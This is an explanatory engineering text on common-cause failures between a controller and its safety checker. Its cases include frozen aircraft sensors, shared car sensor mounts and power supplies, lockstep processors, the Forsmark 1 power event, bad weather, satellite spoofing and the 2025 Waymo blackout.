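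The crew later slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to demonstrate the protection function. The computers accepted the two frozen readings and rejected the correct one. As the real angle of attack rose towards the stall, the accepted value did not change, so the protection never acted. The pilots were unlikely to notice the problem from their displays, because the minimum speeds displayed were calculated from the same frozen readings.

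A stall warning did sound. Only the third vane can have triggered it, because the other two were stuck at a low angle. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser far into its nose-up range. When the crew added power, the nose rose steeply and they lost control. All seven people on board died. The BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control after an improvised demonstration of protections that the blocked sensors had made unavailable. The crew's choices also mattered, including flying at low altitude and continuing to slow below the speeds in their test programme.

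Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich on 5 November 2014, had almost the same sensor fault with the opposite effect. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found that two of the three vanes had frozen at similar angles during the climb. Again the computers accepted the frozen readings and rejected the correct one. The protection acts at a smaller angle as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 climbed and its Mach number rose, this threshold fell to the frozen value, and the protection pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally.

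The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent by pulling back on the sidestick. They had to keep pulling to hold it level until they consulted engineers on the ground and switched off one of the air-data units. This put the flight controls into a mode without the protection, and the flight continued to Munich. In December 2014 Europe's aviation safety regulator warned that in the worst case, even pulling the sidestick fully back might not stop such a descent.

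Both aircraft had a correct reading, but their computers discarded it. One frozen vane would have caused no trouble, because the computers would have rejected its reading. With two frozen vanes, the same rule prevented a necessary veto on flight 888T and caused an unnecessary one on flight 1829. A safety case that counts only missed vetoes would leave out the harm from unnecessary ones.

### Different sensor types with a shared mount, clock or map

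Cameras, lidar and radar fail for different reasons, so a checker with a different type of sensor can catch more failures. If low sun blinds the doer's camera, a radar can still measure the distance to a pallet on the road. But different sensors on the same car usually share other things, such as the bracket that holds them, the alignment procedure, the clock that timestamps their data or the map used to place their readings on the road.

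*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on faults in sensors that measure a car's surroundings. It sorts camera, lidar and radar faults into five classes by cause.

| Class | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Wear or damage inside the sensor | An ageing laser shortens the lidar's range |
| Environmental | Outside conditions that block or distort the signal | Reflections from nearby structures create false radar targets |
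| Calibration | The sensor's alignment or settings no longer match the values that the software uses | Vibration moves the camera relative to the lidar |
| Software | Errors in the sensor's own embedded software | The sensor delivers images late or in the wrong order |
| Synergistic | Several faults that interact | A cracked camera lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light |

Most self-driving systems combine data from several sensors into one picture, which is called sensor fusion. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion software is often built on the assumption that the sensors degrade independently and that their measurements fit together. They consider this assumption reasonable for a camera blinded by the sun, but say it can fail for calibration, software and synergistic faults. Calibration faults are hard to notice because each sensor still appears healthy on its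 own. The camera's image is sharp and the lidar's points are dense, but the software combines them as if neither sensor had moved.

Suppose the doer's camera and the checker's radar share a roof bracket, and a car-wash brush twists the bracket by two degrees. Both sensors now place a pallet 30 metres ahead about a metre to one side of its true position, which could be enough to put it outside the car's path in both sets of data. Possenti and colleagues recommend monitors that compare sensors with each other to find calibration faults. Such a monitor could detect a camera that has moved relative to the radar, but it would probably miss the twisted bracket, because the two sensors have moved together and their data still match. A sensor mounted elsewhere on the car could expose the error.

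This classification counts timing faults as software faults because they start in the code that processes and timestamps the data. To help others test for them, Possenti and colleagues published a toolkit that adds artificial faults to recorded sensor data. It can delay the data by up to eight frames, which is 0.8 seconds for the camera and lidar and 2 seconds for the slower radar. At 40 km/h, the delivery car covers 9 metres in 0.8 seconds and 22 metres in 2 seconds. If only one sensor is late, its positions will conflict with those from the other sensors, and a timestamp check may find the delay. But if every sensor takes its time from one faulty clock, the timestamps can agree and still be wrong.

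An error in a shared map can also mislead both components. In the design Mobileye published in 2017, the car locates itself by matching camera images to a detailed map, then uses the map to work out the three-dimensional positions of objects in the flat image. If a checker with radar relied on the same map to decide which objects were in the car's lane, an error in the lane's mapped position could make both components conclude that the pallet was on the verge.

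The evidence for these routes is mostly qualitative. The taxonomy shows which faults exist and how they could defeat fusion, but not how often they occur. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity levels of the toolkit's 94 fault routines against real degraded sensors. The toolkit also processes camera, lidar and radar data separately and adds at most one fault to each frame, so anyone testing a shared cause, such as the twisted bracket, would have to plan matching faults in several sets of data.

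### Different physics and no shared parts

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a self-driving design built around two separate channels, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. The company contrasts this with ordinary sensor fusion, in which all the sensors contribute to a single model and the car depends on all of them together. To show that each channel could drive alone, Mobileye ran one fleet of test cars without radar or lidar and another without cameras.

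Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compared the company's two-channel design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison fits software crashes, which have little to do with where the phones are, better than it fits perception errors. Both channels must interpret the same street at the same moment, and some streets are harder for both.

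The design also promises to save a great deal of testing. In the 2017 paper, Mobileye aims for no more than one accident caused by a sensing mistake in a billion hours of driving. Demonstrating this directly would take more than a billion hours of test data. The paper proposes three sensing subsystems and a majority decision. It divides dangerous mistakes into misses, in which a subsystem fails to report a danger, and ghosts, in which it reports a danger that does not exist. Let p be the highest probability of either mistake in any one subsystem, and suppose that for every pair of subsystems and each type of mistake:

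P(both make the mistake) ≤ c × p²

The factor c measures how far the pair departs from independence, and equals 1 if they are independent. The probability that the majority is wrong is at most 6cp². If p is 10⁻⁵ and c is 1, this bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. According to the paper, testing each subsystem separately would then need on the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses the same reasoning for two channels, and sets the probability that both fail at p².

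With these numbers, c can be no higher than about 1.7, so the subsystems have to be very nearly independent. Mobileye expects them to be because of how the sensors work physically. Radar works well in bad weather, but metal objects can confuse it, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that it makes the camera miss objects and the lidar report ghosts, because droplets reflect the lidar's pulses. Since the calculation treats misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not count as the same mistake. The ghosts would also make the car drive slowly, which would reduce the danger.

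The argument about radar is stronger than the one about lidar because, as Possenti and colleagues note, fog, rain and snow also reduce a lidar's range and the number of points it returns. A lidar in fog can therefore miss a distant pallet, just as a camera can. Mobileye's later two-channel design is less exposed because it pairs the lidar with radar, though the radar must then detect the pallet alone.

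### How strongly perception errors correlate

Measured errors from neural networks suggest how hard it is to achieve near-independence. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving*, trained networks to classify small images and recorded which images each network got wrong. They calculated the correlation ρ between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two networks always fail on the same images.

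| Images | Difference between the networks | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | Same training images | 0.71 |
| Handwritten letters | Different training images | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | Same training images | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | Different training images | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Three-dimensional digits | Each network has a different viewing angle | about 0.24 |

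In the first four rows, giving the networks different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. Separate training images helped somewhat. Two networks that differed in all these respects each misread about 10% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, both would have misread the same letter about 1% of the time, but a correlation of 0.58 implies about 6%.

The last row is the closest to using different sensors. Five networks each viewed the same digit from a different angle, and each was right 70% to 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on roughly one digit in 1,000. They were all wrong on about 3% of digits, some 30 times as many. Different views reduced the correlation much more than different software did, but part of the drop may be because this task was harder and the networks made many more errors.

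The researchers also tried to train networks to make different mistakes. A mild version improved a pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point. Stronger versions brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

For two channels with the same small failure probability p, the link between correlation and joint failure is approximately:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

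The correlation therefore has nearly the same effect as the beta factor. If p is 10⁻⁵ and ρ is 0.24, the probability that both channels fail is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, 24,000 times what it would be if they were independent. To keep c below 1.7, as Mobileye's calculation requires at this p, the correlation must be below about 7 in a million.

The value of 0.24 is unsuitable for a real car. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ far more than two views of a digit. Their networks were also small and made errors often, while a safety case concerns rare failures of much better systems. Still, the results show that separate development and separate inputs do not guarantee independence. They also suggest that physical differences between sensors contribute more to independence than differences between programs.

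Even a low correlation would leave the testing problem largely unsolved. In their most favourable case, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that testing a complete perception system directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 would raise that to about 37 billion. Showing by experiment that the correlation is low enough would take about as many images as the direct test, even if the true correlation were zero. A developer who wants to test the channels separately must therefore support the independence claim another way, such as by analysing the physics of each sensor and searching for shared causes.

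In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) ran three driving programs, Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, through the same simulated scenario. They found that switching to another program at the right moment could avoid some of the mistakes of even an advanced one. The programs therefore did not always fail together, though the experiment does not provide a failure rate for a safety case. They also examined more than 2,500 cases from 2021 in which self-driving test cars in California had stopped driving themselves. Limitations of the sensors or software caused five times as many of these as outright faults did, and separate wiring and processors offer little protection against such limitations.

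Even channels with entirely separate sensors usually share a later stage. Mobileye, for example, applies its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formulas to the output of both channels. If those formulas omit a dangerous situation, the car may still drive into it even though both channels can perceive it correctly.

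## When the doer and the checker share a power supply

Separate sensors give the delivery car little protection if the lidar, the radar and both processors all stop when one battery fails. The effect of a power fault depends on whether the voltage disappears, drops or rises.

### The path from the battery to the processors

Suppose the car's doer and checker run on separate cards. The main battery supplies several hundred volts for the motor, and a converter lowers this to 12 volts for the electronics. A regulator on each card lowers the 12 volts to the roughly one volt its processor needs. The current returns to the converter through the car's metal body, called the ground. Each processor also needs a clock, a circuit whose regular pulses time the processor's steps.

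| Part | Do the doer and checker share it? | What a fault there can do |
|---|---|---|
| Main battery | Yes | Cut off both cards, the sensors and the brake controller |
| Converter | Yes | Send too little or too much voltage to both cards |
| Ground connection | Yes, if both cards use the same bolt | Lower the voltage across both cards |
| Regulator | Only if they are on the same card | Stop both processors, or make them miscalculate |
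| Clock | Only if they are on the same card | Stop both processors, or make them miscalculate |

*Dependent Failure Analysis For Safety-Critical IP And SoCs* (Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko) classifies power and clock networks as "coupling factors", the shared features through which one root cause can reach several parts of a chip.

A shared ground connection is easy to overlook. Suppose corrosion adds 0.02 ohms of resistance at a bolt that grounds both cards and the brake motor. When the motor draws 50 amps, the voltage across both cards falls by 1 volt. This happens during hard braking, when the checker and fallback matter most.

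### Loss, low voltage and high voltage

A complete loss of power stops both the doer and the checker. Tummeltshammer and Steininger (2009), in *On the role of the power supply*, note that designers can handle this fairly easily if the system has a safe state. They consider short power disturbances much more dangerous, because the processors may keep running and produce wrong results.

Low voltage causes errors because it slows a processor's circuits. Suppose a clock pulse arrives every 10 nanoseconds and the slowest calculation normally takes 9. If a voltage dip slows the circuits by 15%, that calculation takes 10.35 nanoseconds, and the processor stores a wrong value before the right one is ready. The doer might then steer towards the pallet while the checker overestimates the distance to it. Once the voltage recovers, both processors may show no sign of a fault.

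High voltage can do permanent damage. If the delivery car's converter fails and puts 40 volts on the 12-volt line, it may destroy both cards. Damage can also spread to a card that has its own supply, for example through a data cable from the damaged card.

Analog Devices' *Designing Power Supplies for Industrial Functional Safety* (2026) recommends overvoltage protection and supply monitoring as part of a safe design. But protection can itself create a common failure. If the doer's and checker's cards both switch off at 16 volts, a surge to 18 volts shuts them down together, though it leaves the hardware intact.

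### Stopping safely when the power fails

Many robot arms have spring-applied brakes. While the power is on, an electromagnet holds each brake open against a spring. When the power fails, the spring closes the brake and the arm stops, even if the doer and the checker have both stopped working. Tordeux, Julitz and colleagues call a system fail-safe if it moves to a predefined safe state after a failure, and fail-operational if it keeps its full function (*System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0*, 2024).

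Spring-applied brakes work well when power fails completely but less well when the voltage only drops. An electromagnet needs less current to hold a brake open than to open it, so a robot arm may keep moving at a voltage that makes its processors miscalculate. Designers can prevent this with a monitor that cuts the electromagnet's current before the voltage falls that far. They also have to make sure that the stopped state is safe, since a robot that lifts by suction may drop its load when the pump stops.

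A car at speed cannot reach a safe state instantly. At 110 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 4.4 seconds and 67 metres to stop. If springs clamped its wheels with no power for the steering or the anti-lock system, it could skid off a bend. An aircraft with electronic flight controls needs power until it has landed.

Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020) explain in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* that the requirement changes at Level 3, where the car drives itself and the driver does not have to watch the road. Because the driver may not take over when asked, the car must keep working after a fault for long enough to brake safely.

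This takes little energy. If the computers, sensors, brakes and steering together draw 2 kilowatts for 30 seconds, they use about 17 watt-hours, roughly 3% of what an ordinary 12-volt car battery holds. It is harder to ensure that whatever disables the main supply doesn't also disable this reserve.

### Two supplies and the switch between them

The vehicle control system that Fritzsch and colleagues studied has a primary system, a backup system and a redundant power supply. Control software selects normal operation or one of three fallback channels, depending on what has failed. The researchers wanted to prove that the software selects the right mode in time after any single or double failure, including a power outage. They built a mathematical model of the software with 69 state variables and used a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviours for violations of a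 rule.

Such a proof covers only the failures in the model, which Fritzsch and colleagues list as malfunctioning control units, communication failures and power outages. Each step of the model stands for 10 milliseconds, so a shorter voltage dip would begin and end within one step. They acknowledge that simplifying a system in this way can leave out some kinds of failure.

Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, separate the main system and the fallback further by giving a separate safety controller its own sensors and network. The simplest emergency channel uses no sensors and just stops the car. They also assume that the safety controller has access to the chips that manage power. It could then restart a faulty processor, but a fault in the safety controller might also switch off a healthy one.

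In a typical dual-supply car, two power branches each have their own battery and supply their own computer, brakes and steering. One converter often charges both batteries, so the branches must be connected. An electronic isolating switch in that connection opens when the voltage on either side goes too high or too low. Design tools can check that the doer and the checker are in separate power regions, but the switch is part of both regions.

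The switch has to act quickly. Suppose a short circuit in one branch pulls down the voltage in the other. A card in the healthy branch draws 5 amps, works down to 8 volts and has a 1,000-microfarad capacitor to carry it through brief interruptions. The capacitor can keep the card running for 0.8 milliseconds, so the switch must open within that time.

Even a reliable switch can account for most of the risk of losing both branches. Suppose each branch suffers a short circuit once in 100,000 hours, and the switch fails to open once in 1,000 attempts. Short circuits then disable both branches at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The chance that both branches fail independently during a one-hour journey is 10⁻¹⁰, which is 200 times lower. The switch stays closed in normal driving, so unless the car tests it regularly, it could be stuck closed for months before anyone noticed.

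A switch that opens too readily and stays open after a harmless dip stops one battery from charging, so that battery may be flat when the car needs it. Nuclear engineers face a similar choice with the devices that disconnect faulty circuits. Duchac and Noël (2011), in *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems*, explain that one that acts too early shuts down equipment unnecessarily, while one that acts too late lets the fault spread. At some plants, such devices have tripped for no good reason and kept power from reaching safety equipment.

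### Why paired processor cores can make the same error

Designers often run a safety-critical program on two identical processor cores at once, with a circuit that reports an error if their outputs differ. This arrangement, called dual-core lockstep, detects most faults that affect only one core. But if both cores make the same error, their outputs still match. Rodrigues, in *Heterogeneous Fault Tolerance Architecture based on Arm and RISC-V Processors*, describes such errors as invisible to the fault-tolerance mechanism.

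A shared power supply can cause common-mode failures. Tummeltshammer and Steininger injected voltage pulses into a dual-core design on a programmable chip. At the most damaging settings, the pulses tended to make the slowest calculations miss the clock tick. Since identical cores have the same slowest calculations, the researchers concluded that the risk of both cores making the same error was not negligible. Tummeltshammer (2009) points out in *Analysis of common cause faults in dual core architectures* that moving the cores to separate chips does not remove this risk if they keep the same supply or clock.

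Tummeltshammer and Steininger (2009), in *Power supply induced common cause faults*, then tested possible remedies on three dual-core processors, one on a programmable chip and two commercial products. The experiments confirmed that a pair of cores with no added protection was vulnerable. Running the cores at slightly different times worked particularly well, as did monitoring the voltage while allowing more time for each calculation.

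Staggered execution works because a disturbance reaches the two cores at different points in the program. If one core runs two steps ahead, the first error in each core will usually affect a different instruction, so the comparison will show a mismatch. Antmicro's *Dual core lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026) describes a current processor whose second core runs a fixed number of clock cycles, chosen by the designer, behind the first. *Variable Delayed Dual-Core Lockstep (VDCLS) Processor for Safety and Security Applications* proposes letting the delay vary within limits, which makes both cores less likely to be at the same vulnerable point.

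The second remedy keeps the processor out of the range where it miscalculates. In the earlier example, lengthening the time between clock pulses from 10 to 12 nanoseconds would let the 9-nanosecond calculation take up to a third longer without causing an error. A voltage monitor could then stop the processor before it miscalculates, but the processor would run 17% slower.

Designers can also add a diversity monitor, a circuit that compares activity inside the two cores and raises an alert when it is so similar that one disturbance could cause the same error in both. The monitor identifies periods when matching outputs are weak evidence that both cores are right, but it does not detect the error itself. Rodrigues goes further and pairs an Arm core with a RISC-V core, which use different instruction sets.

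Steininger and Tummeltshammer (2011), in *Replicated processors on a single die*, give some grounds for optimism. They found that a fault must affect almost the same place in both cores at almost the same time to produce identical outputs. Even small differences between the cores made identical outputs far less likely. Heat, for example, spreads too gradually to be a likely cause.

This result is less reassuring for a doer and a checker. They run different programs, and nothing compares their outputs for equality, so an unsafe action can get through without their errors matching. The doer only has to propose it and the checker accept it. Suppose the delivery car has ten serious voltage dips per 1,000 hours. In each dip, the doer has a 1% chance of proposing an unsafe action, and the checker has an independent 1% chance of accepting it. Both then fail together about once in a million hours,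 a thousand times as often as a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows. Stopping both processors when the voltage drops would prevent this if the fallback has its own power.

### The Forsmark 1 event

On 25 July 2006, one fault outside Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station disabled half of the emergency power system at reactor 1. The reactor had four separate sets of safety equipment, called trains A to D, and any two were enough to keep it safe. Each train had a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). In the UPS, a rectifier turned alternating current into direct current to charge a battery, and an inverter turned direct current back into alternating current for instruments and controls.

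The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009) reconstructs the sequence. A maintenance error caused a short circuit in the 400-kilovolt switchyard outside the plant. The voltage fell, and the plant's generators raised their output voltage to compensate. When circuit breakers then disconnected the plant from the grid, the voltage inside the plant jumped to about 120% of normal. According to KSU, the Swedish nuclear industry's training centre (2007), the switchyard's protection would have cleared the short circuit in a tenth of a second if the maintenance work had not left it disabled.

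The surge reached all four trains. In trains A and B, the inverters shut down to avoid damage. If the rectifiers had disconnected from the incoming supply first, the batteries could have continued to feed the inverters. The designers had not coordinated the rectifier and inverter settings, so the instruments lost power although the batteries were still working.

The same failure then disabled the backup in trains A and B. All four diesel generators started, but each could connect to its train only after a speed sensor detected that it was turning fast enough. That sensor drew its power from the train's UPS. In A and B the sensors had no power, so the generators ran without supplying the safety equipment.

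Trains C and D kept working, but not because they were better designed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency attributes their survival to chance variations in the protective settings. KSU suggests that small differences in the circuits may have reduced the surge in those trains, while Duchac and Noël say the reason is unknown. Whatever the reason, counting two failures out of four understates the danger, because all four trains faced the same hazard.

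The loss of two out of four signals triggered the plant's automatic protection. It shut the reactor down, as intended, but also opened valves that released steam from the reactor, which was unnecessary and lowered the water level. The two working trains kept the core cool, but the level fell to 1.9 metres above the top of the core before it recovered. Triggering a protective action when power is lost therefore helps only if that action is safe in the circumstances.

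Some of the operators' screens also went blank, and they had no confirmation that half of the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, were fully inserted. They used neutron detector readings to work out that the reactor had shut down. After 22 minutes they reconnected trains A and B to power from outside the plant, and the missing displays returned. SKI and SSI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), the Swedish regulators' account, reports that the core had enough cooling throughout and that no radioactive material escaped.

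The event was rated level 2 instead of level 1 on the seven-level international scale because of the common-cause failure, according to the official event notice, which the Laka Foundation reproduces. Before the plant could restart, the regulator required a battery-backed network that could withstand larger surges, control-room displays that would survive a power loss and a secure electrical supply from the diesel generators, according to a notice published by Nord Pool (2006), the Nordic electricity exchange. The plant's owners moved the generators' controls to a direct-current supply, the European Nuclear Society reports. Direct-current supplies had kept working in all four trains during the event.

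### Why four backup trains were not enough

Forsmark's original supplies used an electric motor to turn a generator. The momentum of the heavy rotating parts carried the supplies through brief surges and dips. In 1993 the plant replaced these machines with solid-state units, and nobody properly analysed how the new units would respond to a large surge. KSU reports that in the supplier's later tests, the protection worked as expected between 85% and 110% of normal voltage. The surge was outside that range, and the plant's safety analysis had not considered such an event.

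Two years later, a surge at Olkiluoto 1 in Finland reached 150% of normal. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems* (2013) argues that neither redundancy nor diversity can make up for a design that leaves out conditions the equipment will meet. This is clearly true of redundancy, since four identical units with the same weakness can all fail in the same surge. The claim may be too strong for diversity. If two of Forsmark's trains had kept the old rotating machines, those trains would probably have survived the surge there, even though nobody had predicted it.

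The diesel generators' dependence on the UPS was easier to find. Duchac and Noël report that another plant of very similar design had already removed it, but that Forsmark's staff probably did not know. They also reviewed about 120 electrical disturbances at nuclear plants from 1985 to 2008. Loss of power to safety equipment accounted for 47% of the main failures. Losing the supply to instruments and controls generally had worse consequences than losing a main power line. Plants reported these events voluntarily, so the figures do not show how often such failures occur.

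### What carries over to autonomous systems

The delivery car could have the same hidden dependence as Forsmark's generators. Suppose its backup battery is fully charged, but the circuit that connects the battery takes its power from the main branch. A test that disconnects the main converter while a technician's charger still powers that circuit would miss the problem. Engineers therefore need to test the backup with no power on the main branch, and again with the main branch's voltage too low and too high.

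Identical protective settings are another shared weakness, and so are replacement parts that do the same job but respond differently to a surge. A developer who replaces one converter with a newer model may need to repeat the voltage tests on both branches, even if no software has changed.

A car's remote operator can lose sight of a hazard much as the operators at Forsmark lost their displays. If one fault disables the doer, the cameras and the radio link, the remote operator cannot see the hazard or send a command. Separate power in the car would not help if a city-wide blackout shut down the mobile network.

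The delivery car has much less time to recover than Forsmark had. According to KSU, a core meltdown at Forsmark would have become very probable only if all four trains had stayed without power and the operators had been unable to begin correcting the situation within eight hours. At 40 km/h, the car covers 11 metres every second, so its fallback has to work automatically, before anyone diagnoses the fault. Forsmark also had a hydraulic system, which had already inserted the control rods. The car may have mechanical brakes, but if it loses all electrical power, there is no driver to apply them.

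The size of the Forsmark surge does not apply to a moving car either, because the surge came from large generators connected to a national grid, while the car has its own isolated supply. Engineers have to find the limits of that supply by measuring what happens when its converter fails, its battery disconnects or its largest motor suddenly stops.

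## When one environmental condition degrades action, sensing and fallback together

The delivery car can also lose its checker's protection when every part works and has full power, for example if the pallet lies in a street covered with freezing slush.

The slush increases the car's stopping distance. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, typical of dry tarmac, a car at 40 km/h needs about 9 metres to stop. With a coefficient of 0.2, it needs about 31 metres. A checker that uses the dry-road coefficient will veto the doer's action too late.

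Slush also makes odometry, the car's estimate of distance travelled from wheel rotation, less accurate. Wheels that slip under braking turn more slowly than the car moves. If the odometer under-reads by 20% over 30 metres, it records 24 metres, and software that relies on it places the pallet 6 metres farther ahead than it is.

Meanwhile, passing traffic throws slush onto the camera lens, the lidar window and the plastic cover of the radar. Radar works well in fog, but a wet layer on its cover absorbs and reflects the signal. The fallback needs grip to stop the car, and the remote operator sees the road through the same dirty cameras. All of these parts might pass their tests an hour later in a warm workshop.

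### Why separate failures still coincide

Suppose engineers have removed every shared part from the doer and the checker, so that the two fail independently in any one kind of weather. The probability that both fail is still higher than the product of their average failure probabilities, because both fail more often when the road is slushy.

Let c stand for the conditions on a demand, and let a(c) and b(c) be the probabilities that the doer and the checker fail in those conditions. Independence within each condition means that both fail with probability a(c) × b(c). Averaging over all conditions gives:

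P(both fail) = average of a(c) × average of b(c) + Cov(a, b)

This covariance is positive if both probabilities rise in the same conditions.

Eckhardt and Lee published a model of this kind in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. In their model, c is the input to the program. If two components have the same failure probability in every condition, the covariance equals the variance of that probability across conditions. A variance cannot be negative, so the two components fail together more often than independent components would, unless all conditions are equally hard.

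The table gives an example in which slush is present on 1% of demands.

| Conditions | Share of demands | Doer fails | Checker fails | Contribution to joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Slush | 1% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 100% | 0.000599 | 0.000599 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Multiplying the two averages gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, or one joint failure in about 2.8 million demands. The true rate is one in 40,000, about 70 times as high. Slush accounts for more than 99.9% of the joint failures. A beta factor of about 4% would give the same total, even though the doer and the checker share no part that could fail.

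The checker misses 4.2% of the doer's unsafe actions, so its coverage is 95.8%. Most of those actions come in slush, where the checker also misses more. If unsafe actions were spread evenly over all demands, it would miss only 0.06% of them.

Testing may not expose the problem. Testing only on dry roads would give a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁸, about 2,500 times too low. A programme of 10,000 demands with a realistic mix of weather would include about 100 in slush. The doer would fail on about five of those, and the expected number of joint failures would be 0.25, so most programmes of this size would record none. Testers would have to seek out slush and then weight the results by how often it occurs.

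The fallback can also fail, so the car can hit the pallet if the doer fails and either the checker or the fallback fails too. If the fallback has the same failure probabilities as the other two, the chance of harm is 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Assuming the failures were independent would give 7.2 × 10⁻⁷.

Making the doer and the checker ten times better on dry roads would barely change these totals. Using a checker that has trouble in different weather from the doer would help far more. If the checker's bad 1% of conditions never overlapped with the doer's, both would fail on only 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ of demands, a lower rate than if their failures were independent.

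### Fog, rain and spray

Fog can degrade a camera and a lidar together because its droplets scatter visible light and the lidar's near-infrared light in much the same way. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which a dark object's contrast against the sky falls to 5%. If light fades exponentially with distance, then in fog with a visibility of V metres, the contrast at a distance of d metres is about e^(−3d/V). A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fog multiplies its strength by about e^(−6d/V), in addition to the normal loss with distance.

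With a visibility of 50 metres, the formulas give these values:

| Distance to object | Contrast left for the camera | Lidar signal compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 55% | 30% |
| 20 metres | 30% | 9% |
| 30 metres | 17% | 2.7% |
| 50 metres | 5% | 0.25% |

A camera-based doer and a lidar-based checker therefore both get worse as the fog thickens. At 30 metres in this fog, the pallet's reflection may be too weak for the lidar to detect.

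Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, several hundred times the width of a typical fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens and clutters the signal. The spray behind a lorry is harder to plan for because it is local. It can hide a stationary car from both the camera and the lidar even when the weather report mentions only light rain. Dust causes the same problem for robots in mines and on farms. Radar can back up a camera well in fog, but much less well when slush covers both sensors.

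These calculations show how much signal is left, not how often software will miss the pallet. That also depends on the software, since a good program may find an object at 17% contrast while a poor one misses it at 50%. To estimate a(c), b(c) and their covariance, developers have to record all the sensors on the same drives in bad weather and count the objects that the doer and the checker both miss.

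### False satellite positions

Radio interference is also an environmental condition, although people usually cause it. A GPS or other satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. A jammer drowns out those signals, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position. A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals, which may make the receiver report a false position without warning.

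On many airliners, a false position can cause errors in both the navigation system and the terrain-warning system. The navigation system uses the position to steer the aircraft along its route. The terrain-warning system, which acts as a checker on the pilots and the autopilot, looks up the same position in a stored map and sounds an alarm if there is high ground ahead.

Suppose an aircraft is descending through cloud along a valley, and counterfeit navigation signals shift its calculated position 10 km to the west. The autopilot turns east to get back on course, which takes the aircraft towards a ridge. The terrain-warning system checks the map at the false position, which is over the valley floor, and gives no warning. A second receiver would not help, because it would pick up the same counterfeit signals and calculate the same false position.

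A false position can also trigger an alarm when there is no danger, as crews flying near conflict zones have reported. Pilots who get several false alarms in a row may ignore the next one or switch the function off, and then have no terrain warning when they need it later in the flight.

Some terrain-warning functions use a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground to measure height and needs no satellite position. But it measures only the height above the ground directly below the aircraft. If the ground starts to rise 1.5 km before a ridge, an aircraft flying at 130 metres per second reaches the ridge less than 12 seconds after the reading first changes. Inertial navigation, which tracks movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers, does not use satellite signals either, but its errors grow over time. Many systems correct those errors with satellite positions, which can introduce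 the false position.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions, some in the middle, with their hazard lights flashing.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Tow-truck operators said they spent hours removing cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road after hearing that some were blocking emergency vehicles.

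The cars' rule for dark traffic lights was to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. The worker sends back advice but does not drive the car. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. This created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

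For example, suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, 5 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If a blackout raises this to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one waits 15 minutes for a worker. Waymo has not published the real figures.

The service in this example fails because it was sized for cars that need help at different times, and the blackout made them all need help at once. The workers are as fast and careful as before. Waymo's account fits this explanation. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was adapting them to the size of its fleet.

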